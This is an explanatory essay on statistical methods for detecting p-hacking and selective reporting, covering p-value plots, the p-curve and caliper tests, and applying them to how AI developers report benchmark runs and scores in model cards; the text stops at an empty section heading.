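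They intended the plot for informal use and thought it could give a useful overview with as few as 15 p-values, but they warned that it is less reliable when the tests are related. In data on the clothing and intelligence of 1,725 schoolchildren, they estimated that about 40 of 90 overlapping comparisons were true nulls, with a standard error of 8. The standard error would have been 4.5 if they had ignored the overlap. In an experiment on mice, the five or six smallest of 36 p-values departed from the line, and all came from tests that included the same unusual count.

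### Many studies of one hypothesis

Young and Kindzierski use what they call a slight modification of this plot to examine meta-analyses, in which every study addresses the same question. They take one result from each study, usually a relative risk with its 95% confidence interval. A relative risk is the risk under one condition divided by the risk under another, so a value of 1 means the two risks are equal.

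They then need a p-value for each result. Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the P value from a confidence interval*, explain how to recover one. For a relative risk RR with an interval from L to U, the calculation uses natural logarithms:

standard error = (ln U − ln L)/(2 × 1.96)

z = ln RR/standard error

p ≈ exp(−0.717z − 0.416z²), ignoring any minus sign on z.

A p-value can be calculated from a relative risk and its confidence interval. *Main Air Pollutants and Myocardial Infarction* (Mustafić, Jabre and colleagues, 2012) lists a study of ozone and heart attacks by Ruidavets and colleagues with a relative risk of 1.123 and a 95% interval from 1.039 to 1.214. The natural logarithms of these three numbers are 0.116, 0.038 and 0.194. The standard error is (0.194 − 0.038)/(2 × 1.96) = 0.040, so z is 0.116/0.040 = 2.9 and the p-value is between 0.003 and 0.004. Mustafić and colleagues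 give 0.003. For a 90% interval, 1.645 replaces 1.96.

Leaving out the logarithms can change the p-values a lot. Young and Kindzierski (2018), in *Supplemental Information for meta-analysis evaluation*, left them out for a meta-analysis of apathy and dementia. One study had a risk ratio of 4.83 and an interval from 2.09 to 11.18. The interval excludes 1, so the p-value must be below 0.05. The formula with logarithms gives 0.0002, but their table has 0.099. Of the 11 studies in the table, two others also have p-values above 0.05 although their intervals exclude 1, and another has a p-value of 0.02 although its interval includes 1. The error is much smaller when the ratios are close to 1 and the intervals are narrow, as in most air-pollution research.

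The last step is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and plot each one against its rank, which puts the smallest at the lower left. If no study has an effect, the points should rise in a roughly straight line from near 0 to near 1. Young and Kindzierski call this a 45-degree line, but Hicks (2022) points out in *The P value plot does not provide evidence against air pollution hazards* that the term is loose. One axis runs from 1 to the number of studies and the other from 0 to 1, so the angle depends on the graph's scale. With 19 studies, the line should rise by about 0.05 per study.

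The table gives Young and Kindzierski's interpretations, which Hicks disputes. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting one that gives a small p-value.

| Shape | Claimed meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Straight line from near 0 to near 1 | Chance, with no effect |
| Shallow line, with most p-values below 0.05 | A consistent real effect |
| "Hockey stick": a flat run of small p-values (the blade), then a steeper line (the handle) | A mixture of studies with an effect, either real or p-hacked, and studies without one |
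| Gap between neighbouring points | Possibly chance, possibly missing studies |

Young and Kindzierski's example of a real effect is a plot of 24 studies of asbestos and a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in which only a few p-values are above 0.05. Their example of no effect is a plot of 29 studies of exercise and death rates in old people, though they admit that this plot looks unusual.

Chance alone makes these plots uneven. Young and Kindzierski generated ten sets of 15 random p-values, as if from ten meta-analyses with no effect and no p-hacking. The smallest p-value in a set ranged from 0.015 to 0.153, and in four sets it was below 0.05. Young and Kindzierski warn that people easily see gaps and hockey sticks in a finished plot, but they usually judge the shape by eye themselves. Hicks found only two cases where Young and his collaborators formally tested whether a curve fitted better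 than a straight line.

Papers draw different conclusions from a hockey stick. In the heart-attack paper, the small p-values could be real effects or p-hacking. *Evaluation of a meta-analysis of ambient air quality as a risk factor* (2020), a paper on asthma attacks, goes further and treats the meta-analysis's overall p-value as invalid. *Statistical reproducibility of meta-analysis research claims for medical mask use* (2023) says only that the overall p-value may be invalid. *Statistical reliability of meta_analysis research claims for gas stove cooking_childhood respiratory health* (2023) adds that readers should treat a plot as ambiguous if its shape doesn't resemble the paper's examples of an effect or no effect.

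### Air pollution and heart attacks

The heart-attack paper is the most detailed example. Its 34 studies come from a meta-analysis of six pollutants by Mustafić and colleagues. The meta-analysis estimates how much the risk of a heart attack rises with each extra 10 micrograms of pollutant per cubic metre of air (1 milligram for carbon monoxide). Most studies reported results for only some of the pollutants, so there were 104 results out of a possible 204. Young and Kindzierski suggest that researchers may have left some of the other 100 unreported, but accept that some of the data may not have existed.

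| Pollutant | Studies | P-values below 0.05 | Largest p-value | Pooled relative risk (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone | 19 | 9 | 0.78 | 1.003 (0.997–1.010) |
| Carbon monoxide | 20 | 7 | 0.95 | 1.048 (1.026–1.070) |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 21 | 8 | 0.79 | 1.011 (1.006–1.016) |
| Sulphur dioxide | 14 | 5 | 0.99 | 1.010 (1.003–1.017) |
| Particles up to 10 µm | 17 | 5 | 0.90 | 1.006 (1.002–1.009) |
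| Particles up to 2.5 µm | 13 | 7 | 0.66 | 1.025 (1.015–1.036) |

Many papers gave results for several time lags. For these, Mustafić and colleagues used the lag most common among studies of the same pollutant, not the one with the strongest result. But if a paper had published only its best lag, they would have had to use that one.

Young and Kindzierski explain their reading with the ozone plot. In order, its 19 p-values are 0.001 (three times), 0.003, 0.009, 0.01, 0.02 (twice), 0.04, 0.12, 0.14, 0.19, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.42, 0.74 and 0.78. Nine are below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. These nine form the blade of the hockey stick, and the other ten form the handle. Young and Kindzierski think the gap between 0.42 and 0.74 could be due to chance or to unpublished studies. Chance is a reasonable explanation, because a gap that wide would appear about one time in six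 if ten p-values were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.05 and 1.

They see the same shape for all six pollutants. But the six plots are not independent, because they draw on the same 34 papers. One paper, by Hsieh and colleagues, supplies a p-value of 0.001 to four of the plots.

Young and Kindzierski attribute the shape of these plots to p-hacking. A p-value of 0.001 would be close to proof if a study had asked only one question. If the effect were real, they argue, nearly all well-conducted studies should find it, yet 63 of the 104 p-values are 0.05 or higher. They conclude that the studies are a mixture and that averaging them makes no sense. They consider other explanations, including differences in geography, study size and covariates, but prefer p-hacking as the simplest. They say that the same shape appears in many fields, and that the large search spaces gave researchers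 plenty of opportunity to p-hack.

They also cite large studies that found no link. In one, which Kindzierski co-wrote, researchers ran 600 tests for each of two Canadian cities. About seven were significant in one city and four in the other, and no link appeared in both. But chance alone should produce 30 significant results per city on average, so these tests may have been closely related or may have produced false positives less often than the nominal 5% rate.

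Young and Kindzierski conclude that the meta-analysis "does not provide reliable evidence" of a link between air pollution and heart attacks. *Air Quality and Health Effects*, a set of slides by Young, Kindzierski and Randall, discusses the same case and lists further possible explanations for the small p-values, including publication bias and hypotheses that researchers made up after seeing their results.

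Mustafić and colleagues had already reported that the studies disagreed. I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, ranged from 51% to 93%. When they included only studies with the same lag, I² fell to between 0% and 22% for every pollutant except ozone, and those five links remained significant. Differences in lag may therefore explain much of the disagreement, although two of these smaller analyses had only three studies each. Mustafić and colleagues also found signs of publication bias for carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and the smaller particles, which somewhat supports the suspicion that studies are missing.

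### Effects in opposite directions

A p-value plot doesn't show whether a small p-value indicates a higher or a lower risk. One of the nine small p-values for ozone comes from a 2005 study by Peters and colleagues, in which heart attacks were less common after high ozone (relative risk 0.940, p = 0.01). Young and Kindzierski italicize such p-values in their table, but the plot doesn't distinguish them. The direction matters here because Mustafić and colleagues had found no significant overall link between ozone and heart attacks. In *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust*, Young and Kindzierski (2021) note a similar case in research on meat and health. Their plot for diabetes suggests a real effect, but its smallest p-value is for a decrease in the disease.

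In their background notes, Young and Kindzierski plotted 66 p-values from a British study of air pollution and hospital admissions by Milojevic and colleagues, and wrote that the result "has the appearance of p-hacking". But they added that Milojevic and colleagues had reported every effect they examined, and that most of the small p-values were for associations with fewer admissions. To show the direction of each effect, Young and Kindzierski recommend a volcano plot, which sets each p-value against the size of its effect.

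### From many hypotheses to one

Schweder and Spjøtvoll expected some of the 136 pairs of averages to be equal and others to differ, so a bend in the plot is an ordinary result and helps to estimate how many differences are real. In a meta-analysis, however, all the studies test the same hypothesis, and Young and Kindzierski treat a bend as a sign that something is wrong.

The original estimate is also harder to interpret in this setting. Two of the 19 ozone p-values are above 0.5, which suggests four true nulls, but seven are above 0.2, which suggests about nine. A true null would have to be a study of people whose hearts ozone doesn't affect, and the plot can't identify those studies.

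The precision of the tests differs too. In the experiment with 17 groups, every average came from five observations, so all the comparisons were equally precise. The heart-attack studies had between 399 and 302,153 patients or cases. Suppose pollution raised the risk by the same amount everywhere, and one study was large enough to give a typical z of 3, or a p-value of 0.003. A similar study with one thirty-sixth as many patients would have a typical z of 0.5, or a p-value of 0.62. The same real effect could therefore produce both very small and very large p-values. Young and Kindzierski reply that many of the studies without a significant result had narrow confidence intervals, so small samples can't explain all the large p-values.

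## What the shape of a set of p-values reveals about selection

Whether a hockey stick is a sign of p-hacking depends on how p-hackers choose what to report. Some may run every analysis they can think of and report the smallest p-value. Others may stop as soon as a p-value falls below 0.05. These habits give a set of p-values different shapes, and reporting the smallest p-value produces a shape much like that of a real effect.

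### The smallest of several p-values

Suppose that no effect is real and that every study reports the smallest of k independent p-values. The false-alarm formula for k tests then works for any value x, not only for a significance level:

chance that the reported p-value is at most x = 1 − (1 − x)^k.

With k = 27, half of the reported p-values fall below about 0.025 and three quarters below 0.05. In a p-value plot of 20 such studies, the highest point would typically be at about 0.12. Young and Kindzierski interpret a shallow line of mostly small p-values as a consistent real effect, so they would interpret this plot that way even though every finding came from selection.

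A p-value plot looks like a hockey stick if only some studies select their results. If ten studies report the best of 27 attempts and ten report their only attempt, about eight points fall below 0.05 and the rest climb towards 1. Young and Kindzierski suspect this kind of mixture, and the 19 ozone p-values from the heart-attack research allow a rough check. If every study had reported the smallest of k independent p-values, with no real effect, the average would be about 1/(k + 1). The actual average is 0.20, which implies about four attempts per study. But nine of the 19 p-values are significant, when we would expect only three or four, because the smallest of four p-values is below 0.05 only 19% of the time.

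Uneven selection would fit better, but it would have to be extreme in some papers. Three of the ozone studies have a p-value of 0.001, which is typical of the best of about 700 independent attempts. Young and Kindzierski's search spaces are mostly larger than 700, though many of the analyses in them are near-duplicates.

### Stopping at the first significant result

Suppose researchers try one independent analysis after another and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. If there is no real effect, that p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.05, however many analyses failed before it. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) reports a simulation with 11 unrelated outcomes and no real effects. About 24% of the simulated searches found a significant result in the predicted direction, and the significant p-values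 were evenly spread.

This habit does make the frequency of p-values drop at the 0.05 threshold. If researchers give up after 27 tries and report the smallest p-value they found, p-values just below 0.05 are about twice as common as those just above it. With a limit of two tries, the difference is less than 3%.

The pattern changes again when each attempt differs only slightly from the one before. In *P-Curve*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons simulated researchers who compare two groups of 20 people each, with no real difference between the groups. Whenever the result is not significant, the researchers add five people to each group, up to 40 per group. Each addition changes the p-value only a little, so a p-value that crosses 0.05 often ends up just below it. Significant p-values near 0.05 are therefore more common than those near zero. A developer who kept adding test questions until its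 model's lead became significant could produce the same pattern.

The table compares independent attempts with real effects. A study's power is the chance that it gets a p-value below 0.05 when the effect is real. The ratios for real effects come from Simonsohn and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the formulas above.

| Situation | Reported p-values below 0.05 | P-values below 0.01 for each one between 0.04 and 0.05 |
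| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect, one attempt | 5% | 1.0 |
| No effect, smallest of 3 | 14% | 1.1 |
| No effect, smallest of 10 | 40% | 1.4 |
| No effect, smallest of 27 | 75% | 2.9 |
| No effect, stop below 0.05, up to 27 tries | 75% | 1.0 |
| Real effect, 33% power | 33% | 4.1 |
| Real effect, 46% power | 46% | About 6 |
| Real effect, 79% power | 79% | About 18 |

Picking the smallest p-value imitates a weak effect more easily than a strong one. Each study would need about 45 independent attempts to match the ratio for 46% power, and about 70 for 79% power.

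### Hockey sticks without p-hacking

Hicks simulated studies with no p-hacking and checked whether the supposed signs of it still appeared in the plots. Each study compared two groups of 26 people, and each plot contained 20 studies. Hicks generated 500 plots for each of seven conditions: no effect, five sizes of real effect from very small to very large, and a mixture in which each study had an even chance of examining people with no response or people with a large one.

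Hicks judged the results by the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that a feature of a plot is evidence for a claim only if the feature would probably be absent if the claim were false. Young and his co-authors also cite Mayo and have repeatedly called their plot a "severe test", her term for a test that meets this standard.

Every example plot that Hicks printed for moderate effects, large effects and the mixture showed a hockey stick. In the moderate case, all 20 studies were studying the same effect, but each had only a 42% chance of detecting it. About eight therefore got a p-value below 0.05 and formed the blade, while the other 12 formed the handle. The ozone plot has a similar share of significant results, nine out of 19, but one of the nine points the other way, so a single shared effect does not fully explain that plot.

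Hicks's supplement to the paper gives counts of the features a computer can detect. In the table, a "gap" is a jump of more than 0.125 between neighbouring p-values. A "no-effect slope" is within 10% of the slope expected when there is no effect. A "bend" means a curve fitted the points significantly better than a straight line.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Plots with a gap | Plots with a no-effect slope | Plots with a bend |
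| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84% | 61% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 61% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 56% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 16% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Mixture of 0 and 0.8 | 99% | 45% | 96% |

Gaps are therefore useless as a sign of p-hacking, and they may even be slight evidence against it. If all 20 studies had reported the smallest of 27 independent p-values, the points would be so close together that only about 2% of plots would have a gap this wide.

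The test for a bend also gives far too many false positives. It found a bend in 54% of plots with no effect, when a test at the 0.05 level should find one in about 5%. This is probably because the test treats the points as independent, but sorting the p-values makes each one depend on its neighbours. Young and his collaborators used a test of this kind in their two formal checks.

Straight lines are only a little more informative. A slope close to the no-effect value turned up in 61% of plots with no effect and 56% of plots with a small one, so it can't distinguish between them. Hicks also tried a stricter test, which requires good evidence that the slope is that close. The test was passed by 21% of the no-effect plots, 13% of those with a small effect and none of those with a moderate one. A careful analyst can therefore use the slope to argue against a moderate effect, but judging it by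 eye, as Young and his collaborators seem to do, is less sensitive.

Hicks argues that this matters for air pollution because its estimated effects are very small. By a rough conversion, a relative risk of 1.05 corresponds to 0.03 standard deviations. But the shape of the plot also depends on the size of the studies, and the heart-attack studies were much larger than the simulated ones. The main simulation therefore shows that a straight line can't rule out effects that the studies were too small to find. Hicks also ran an analysis that varied the power to detect a very small effect.

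The simulation contained no p-hacking, so it measures the plot's false alarms but not how often the plot would detect real p-hacking. The formula for the smallest p-value partly answers the second question by showing that heavy, uniform selection would look like a real effect on the plot. Researchers continued to use the plot after Hicks's paper, for instance in the 2023 papers on masks and gas stoves.

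### The p-curve

Young and his collaborators sometimes cite the p-curve in support of their plot, but it is a different tool. Simonsohn and colleagues designed it for fields where results with p-values above 0.05 often go unpublished. They look only at how the p-values below 0.05 are distributed.

In p-curve analysis, real effects should produce more p-values near 0.01 than near 0.05, a pattern called right skew. With no effect and no p-hacking, the curve should be flat. Left skew, with more p-values near 0.05, suggests intense p-hacking. A right-skewed set of findings is said to have "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting alone can't explain it. Some findings in the set may still not be real.

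Their original test divides each p-value by 0.05, which gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if there are no real effects. It then adds the natural logarithms of these values and multiplies the sum by −2. For p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, the divided values are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8, and the total is 14.7. If there were no real effects, the probability of a total at least this large would be 0.023, so these three findings count as significantly right-skewed. P-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 would not, because the probability would be 0.22.

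A curve can fail this test because there is no effect or because it includes too few p-values. To separate these cases, Simonsohn and colleagues also test whether the curve is flatter than it would be if every study had 33% power. They conclude from this second test that a set of three p-values, 0.040, 0.045 and 0.049, lacks evidential value. The set of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 remains inconclusive.

They tried the method on two groups of 20 studies from a leading psychology journal. The first group was randomised experiments that reported their results only after adjusting for another variable, which they suspected was a sign of p-hacking. Its curve was significantly left-skewed. The second group came from papers without words such as "excluded" or "covariate", and its curve was strongly right-skewed. They had predicted this difference, which is encouraging. But even the second curve resembled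 the one expected from studies with 33% power, and it rose slightly near 0.05.

Anyone who draws a p-curve must choose one p-value per study, and that choice can also be selective. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend fixing a rule for including studies in advance, publishing a table of the chosen results, and repeating the analysis with any reasonable alternatives.

A right-skewed curve also does not show that researchers have interpreted a finding correctly. Data Colada, the blog of the p-curve's inventors, notes that the method can distinguish findings that will replicate from those that won't, but not causes from correlations. Similarly, a model that had memorised leaked test items would beat its rivals with very small p-values every time, producing a strongly right-skewed p-curve.

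### The objection about the smallest p-value

Whether a right-skewed p-curve indicates a real effect depends on how researchers p-hack. Simonsohn and colleagues suspected that p-hackers usually stop once they reach significance instead of looking for the lowest p-value available. Ulrich and Miller (2015), in *p-Hacking by Post Hoc Selection With Multiple Opportunities*, objected that researchers might run several tests and report the smallest p-value, which would make the p-curve right-skewed even with no real effect, as in the rows for 10 and 27 attempts in the first table.

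The problem grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a reader collects 20 significant results, all from studies with no real effect. The current version of the test should wrongly find right skew one time in 20. It does so about one time in seven if each result is the smallest of ten independent p-values, and about half of the time if each is the smallest of 27.

*Better P-Curves*, the reply by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, concluded that reporting only the smallest p-value is very uncommon. It also added a "half p-curve", which uses only p-values below 0.025, to catch researchers who aim for a p-value more impressive than 0.05. Under the combined rule, a set of p-values counts as having evidential value if the half curve is significantly right-skewed at the 0.05 level, or if both curves are at the 0.10 level. In the example with 27 attempts, this rule reduces the false positives from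 about half to roughly a quarter.

Their judgement about what is common concerns academic studies, where 0.05 is often the threshold for publication. AI developers have no such threshold. A developer that tries 27 prompts and announces the highest score is also choosing the smallest p-value against any rival whose score is fixed, so Ulrich and Miller's scenario naturally fits headline results.

### Bunching around 0.05

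Analysts use caliper tests to detect whether researchers stop once their results reach the significance threshold. The tests are usually applied to z, the ratio of an effect to its standard error, which reaches 1.96 when the p-value falls to 0.05. An analyst counts the results in a narrow band on each side of 1.96. If results just above 1.96 are much more common than results just below it, the analyst concludes that researchers have been working to get their results past the threshold.

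Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, leave caliper tests out of their comparison because real effects can also cause bunching. Suppose that every study has 85% power, so that z is 3 on average. Values of z then become more common as they rise towards 3. About 55% of the results within 0.2 of 1.96 would be on the significant side, even without selection. With enough studies, a caliper test would give a false positive for p-hacking.

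Rounding can have the same effect. *Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2021) reanalysed 49,838 tests from three leading economics journals. In 427 of them, the estimate was exactly twice its standard error, probably in part because the papers reported only a few digits. These results all have a p-value of 0.046, creating a spike just below 0.05. Four of six tests for p-hacking were positive (p < 0.10) on the data as published, but none were after the researchers randomly undid the rounding.

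They found similar problems with p-values collected from papers in six disciplines, including medicine and psychology. Two tests gave positive results for all six disciplines before the rounding was undone. Afterwards, one was positive for three disciplines and the other only for medicine. Benchmark scores, which also change in small steps, could distort the results of these tests in the same way.

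### A limit on what real effects can do

Elliott and colleagues also worked out which distributions of p-values are possible without selection. For most common tests, p-values cannot become more common as they increase from 0 to 1, and their frequency cannot change abruptly, whatever the mixture of real and absent effects. A rise towards 0.05 or a sharp drop just after it is therefore a sign of selection, unless rounding caused it.

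Picking the smallest p-value breaks neither rule. Let g(x) be how common p-values near x are without selection, and let G(x) be the share of them below x. The smallest of k independent p-values then has the distribution

k × (1 − G(x))^(k−1) × g(x).

If g(x) falls as x increases, the whole expression also falls, because 1 − G(x) falls too. A test that looks for a rise or a jump therefore cannot detect this kind of selection, however much data there is.

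But there is also a limit on how common p-values of a given size can be without selection. An effect strong enough to push most p-values below 0.10 would push many of them far below 0.01, while selection from a moderate number of attempts leaves most of them in between. This gives a simple check for one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. No real effect or mixture of effects can put more than about 40% of p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 on average. If there is no effect and each study reports the smallest of ten independent p-values, 56% fall in that range, and with 27 attempts 70% do.

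Under the most favourable conditions, 20 studies could be enough to detect selection. If each reported the best of 27 attempts, about 14 would have p-values between 0.01 and 0.10. Without selection, 14 or more would fall in that range less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the p-values are correct and that the reader also has the studies with p-values above 0.05. If only half of the studies reported the best of 27 and the rest made one attempt each, 40% of the p-values would fall in that range, and the check would not detect the selection. It would also fail if each study reported the best of three attempts.

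In the more realistic simulations by Elliott and colleagues, selection was much harder to detect. They drew samples of 5,000 p-values from studies with no real effects, in which half of the researchers p-hacked, and applied their tests to the p-values below 0.15. In one version, researchers chose among regressions with different combinations of three control variables. When p-hackers stopped once they had a p-value below 0.05, the best test detected p-hacking in 70% of samples. When they reported their smallest p-value, it detected p-hacking in only 4.5%, no more than its false-alarm rate. In another version, where researchers chose among other ingredients of the analysis, the figures were 95% and 14%. Detection improved when p-hackers had more options.

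The original p-curve test and a simple count of p-values on each side of 0.045 did worse. The count detected fewer than 8% of the samples in the first version even when p-hackers stopped at 0.05, because most of their p-values were not that close to the threshold.

### P-hacking or publication bias

Elliott and colleagues then added publication bias, journals' tendency to publish some results and not others. When significant results were ten times as likely as others to be published, their best test was positive in 99.9% of samples in the first version, whether p-hackers stopped at 0.05 or reported the smallest p-value. A positive test may therefore be mostly due to journals' choices. They conclude that p-values alone generally can't be used to distinguish p-hacking from publication bias without further assumptions.

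If one laboratory runs twenty independent tests and publishes only the best, the single published p-value has the same distribution as if twenty laboratories had run one test each and a journal had accepted only the best. The difference matters for assigning blame, but not for deciding how far to discount the result, because in both cases it is the best of twenty attempts.

### The dispute over the p-curve's tests

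Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, advise researchers to stop using the p-curve in its current form. They focus mainly on how its tests combine p-values.

In 2015, the p-curve's inventors replaced the sum of logarithms with a formula that gives less weight to a single very small p-value but great weight to one just below 0.05. In one of Morey and Davis-Stober's examples, three studies have z values of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, and their combined p-value is 0.048, which is just significant. Rounding 1.964 to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to 0.198. They also show that stronger evidence from one study can weaken the combined result. When a study's p-value falls below 0.025, the study enters the half p-curve as its weakest member and can cancel out all the others.

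They also object to how p-curve results are interpreted. A significant result shows only that at least one study in the set has a real effect. In a set of 50, it reveals little about the quality of the other 49, yet researchers often treat it as approval of a whole field. Of the p-curve analyses they reviewed, from 186 papers that cite the 2015 version, 84% found evidential value and only 4% found it lacking. In a well-known dispute about whether expansive postures make people feel and act more powerful, two p-curves led to opposite conclusions. The first covered 34 studies, and the second covered the same 34 plus 21 more.

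Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely accepts that the tests have these properties but argues that the properties rarely matter. A study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value between 0.04988 and 0.05. Adding such a p-value to simulated sets of about ten studies reduced the p-curve's power by 0.1 to 5 percentage points. The p-curve software also shows how the result changes when the user drops the most extreme p-values. In another simulation, lowering every p-value by 0.001 moved the verdict in the wrong direction in at most 2.8% of cases.

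He defends the newer formula because a single tiny p-value may come from an error or fraud, while several moderately small ones are harder to explain away. With five p-values of 0.01, the newer formula gives a combined p-value of 0.03 and the older one gives 0.097. With one p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045, the newer formula gives 0.68 and the older one gives 0.012. Which formula someone prefers will depend on whether they think one extraordinary result should settle the matter or fear that it is a mistake.

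The dispute also concerns the software's estimate of average power. Morey and Davis-Stober describe a case where the true average is 66% but the estimate approaches 87%, however many studies there are. Simonsohn replies that he and his colleagues published a similar case in 2018, that a few studies with very high power cause the error, and that the estimate is close in other varied sets of studies. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) gives an example from real data, in which the p-curve implied that 91% of the findings in a large psychology replication project should replicate, but only 36% did. The site promotes a rival method, and replications can fail for reasons other than low power, but a gap of 55 percentage points is hard to dismiss as an unlikely special case.

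Simonsohn's simulations are a reasonable answer to the criticism that rare p-values will often overturn a p-curve's result. They do not address Ulrich and Miller's objection, because the simulated researchers did not choose among several p-values. A better way of combining p-values would not solve that problem either, since the selection changes them beforehand.

### Which patterns are evidence of what

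The table assumes correctly calculated p-values from independent studies. Readers need only the p-values below 0.05 to use the rows about significant results, but they need all the p-values to use the other rows.

| Pattern | Innocent explanations | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line from near 0 to near 1 | No effect, or studies too small to find one | Little selection in most of the studies |
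| Hockey stick | One moderate effect, or a mixture of effects | Nothing specific |
| Gaps | Chance | Nothing |
| Significant p-values mostly below 0.01 | Real effects | A real difference in at least some studies, unless each made dozens of attempts |
| Significant p-values spread evenly | Very low power | No good evidence of a real effect |
| Significant p-values rising towards 0.05 | Rounding | Repeated small adjustments until the result was significant |
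| Sharp drop just above 0.05 | Rounding | Stopping at 0.05, or publication bias |
| Well over 40% of one-sided p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 | Chance, in a small set | Selection by researchers or by publishers |

The p-value patterns that suggest selection mostly arise when researchers care about the 0.05 threshold. Researchers who simply report their best result leave a weaker trace, which a reader can hope to find only if most of the studies did the same and each had many distinct attempts to choose from. The absence of a suspicious pattern is therefore poor evidence that nobody selected their results.

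None of the patterns shows the number of attempts either. A reader can estimate k from the formula for the smallest p-value, as with the ozone studies, but only by assuming that there is no real effect. An average p-value of 0.036 could mean 27 attempts per study with no effect, or one attempt per study with a real effect and fairly high power. To tell these apart, the reader would need to know how many of the p-values are extremely small, and a single headline result provides only one p-value.

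## What AI evaluation reports disclose about attempts

Readers can't tell from p-values how many attempts a developer made, so they have to look for the number in the developer's own documents. Most large developers publish a model card or system card with each new model, which describes the tests they ran on it. Some of these cards describe the attempts behind the published scores well, but the best evidence about unpublished results comes from an outside evaluator.

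### Attempts behind the published scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, each capability score is the average of five runs with default sampling settings and maximum reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that models carry out by typing commands, Anthropic did more than five runs and reported a standard error.

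The start of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is much briefer. It gives scores of 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, a statement of methods from February 2026, says that the company averages "over multiple trials for smaller benchmarks", which doesn't specify the number of runs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), about a newer model, refers readers to a separate page on methods. *Kimi K3*, a description of a model by its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, lists the settings in detail. The table shows what each of these passages provides for one kind of capability result.

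| Developer and model | Test | Runs and error bars | Settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 15 runs per task, standard error of 1.6 to 2 points | Maximum effort, Claude Code |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4 | None in the opening summary | None in the opening summary |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Deep Think | Smaller benchmarks | "Multiple" runs | Default sampling, one try per question |
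| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | DeepSWE v1.1 | None in the note on this test | Maximum effort, temperature 1.0, Kimi Code |

A developer can get a perfect score on a small test by making enough attempts, just as it can get a harm rate of 0%. A model that solves 95% of questions in the long run has an 8% chance of a perfect score on 50 questions. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one perfect score rises to 55%.

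Reports that detail their test settings let readers compare models more fairly. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 on it with its own scaffold, Kimi Code, but took most rivals' scores from the public leaderboard. It also disclosed K3's score on that leaderboard with a different scaffold, 67.3, which readers can compare with the rivals' scores. Anthropic reports almost the same score for Fable 5.1, 67.4%, but its section on DeepSWE doesn't name the scaffold, so the two models may not be as evenly matched as they look.

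The same model can also score differently under different settings. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, most likely because of the safeguards, since nothing else about the model differs. Anthropic gives both scores in its summary, but only Fable 5.1 is available to everyone.

Developers usually copy their rivals' scores instead of measuring them. Google DeepMind's policy for Deep Think was to use rivals' published figures, at their highest reasoning settings where available. This prevents Google from making a rival look bad by testing it carelessly. But if the rival published the best of several attempts, Google is comparing its own average with the rival's best score.

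### Many runs of few questions

Anthropic's standard errors for Terminal-Bench understate the uncertainty about how the models would do on similar tasks. The published values match the usual formula if n is the number of runs (990 for Fable 5.1 and 660 for Mythos 5.1). This counts 15 runs of one task as 15 different tasks. If the chance of solving a task were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the 66 tasks, the standard error would be about 3.8 points.

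Anthropic seems to have accounted for this on a related benchmark, the 70-task Terminal-Bench-Science. It reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points and explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. On two thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeds at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so extra runs add little information.

The smaller figure is still useful for judging selection among reruns, which all use the same tasks. If Anthropic had repeated the whole 990-run test ten times and published the best result, the score would be at most about 2.4 points too high on average. That could account for most of Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5, but only a small part of its 13.8-point lead over Claude Fable 5.

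Moonshot AI advises people who test its models to do 32 runs of AIME 2025, which gives 960 answers to 30 problems. If the chance of solving a problem is again spread evenly, averaging them cuts the gain from reporting the best of ten attempts from about 11 points for a single run to about 2. More runs don't reduce the standard error from the choice of problems, which stays at about 5 points.

Public leaderboards offer a partial check on developers' own measurements. Anthropic measured 42.0% for the older Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, while the leaderboard shows 44.5%. On the science version, Anthropic measured 24.7% and the leaderboard shows 21.4%. Anthropic's figures make the new model's lead look larger on the first benchmark and smaller on the second, which is what noise would produce.

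### Configurations tried and dropped

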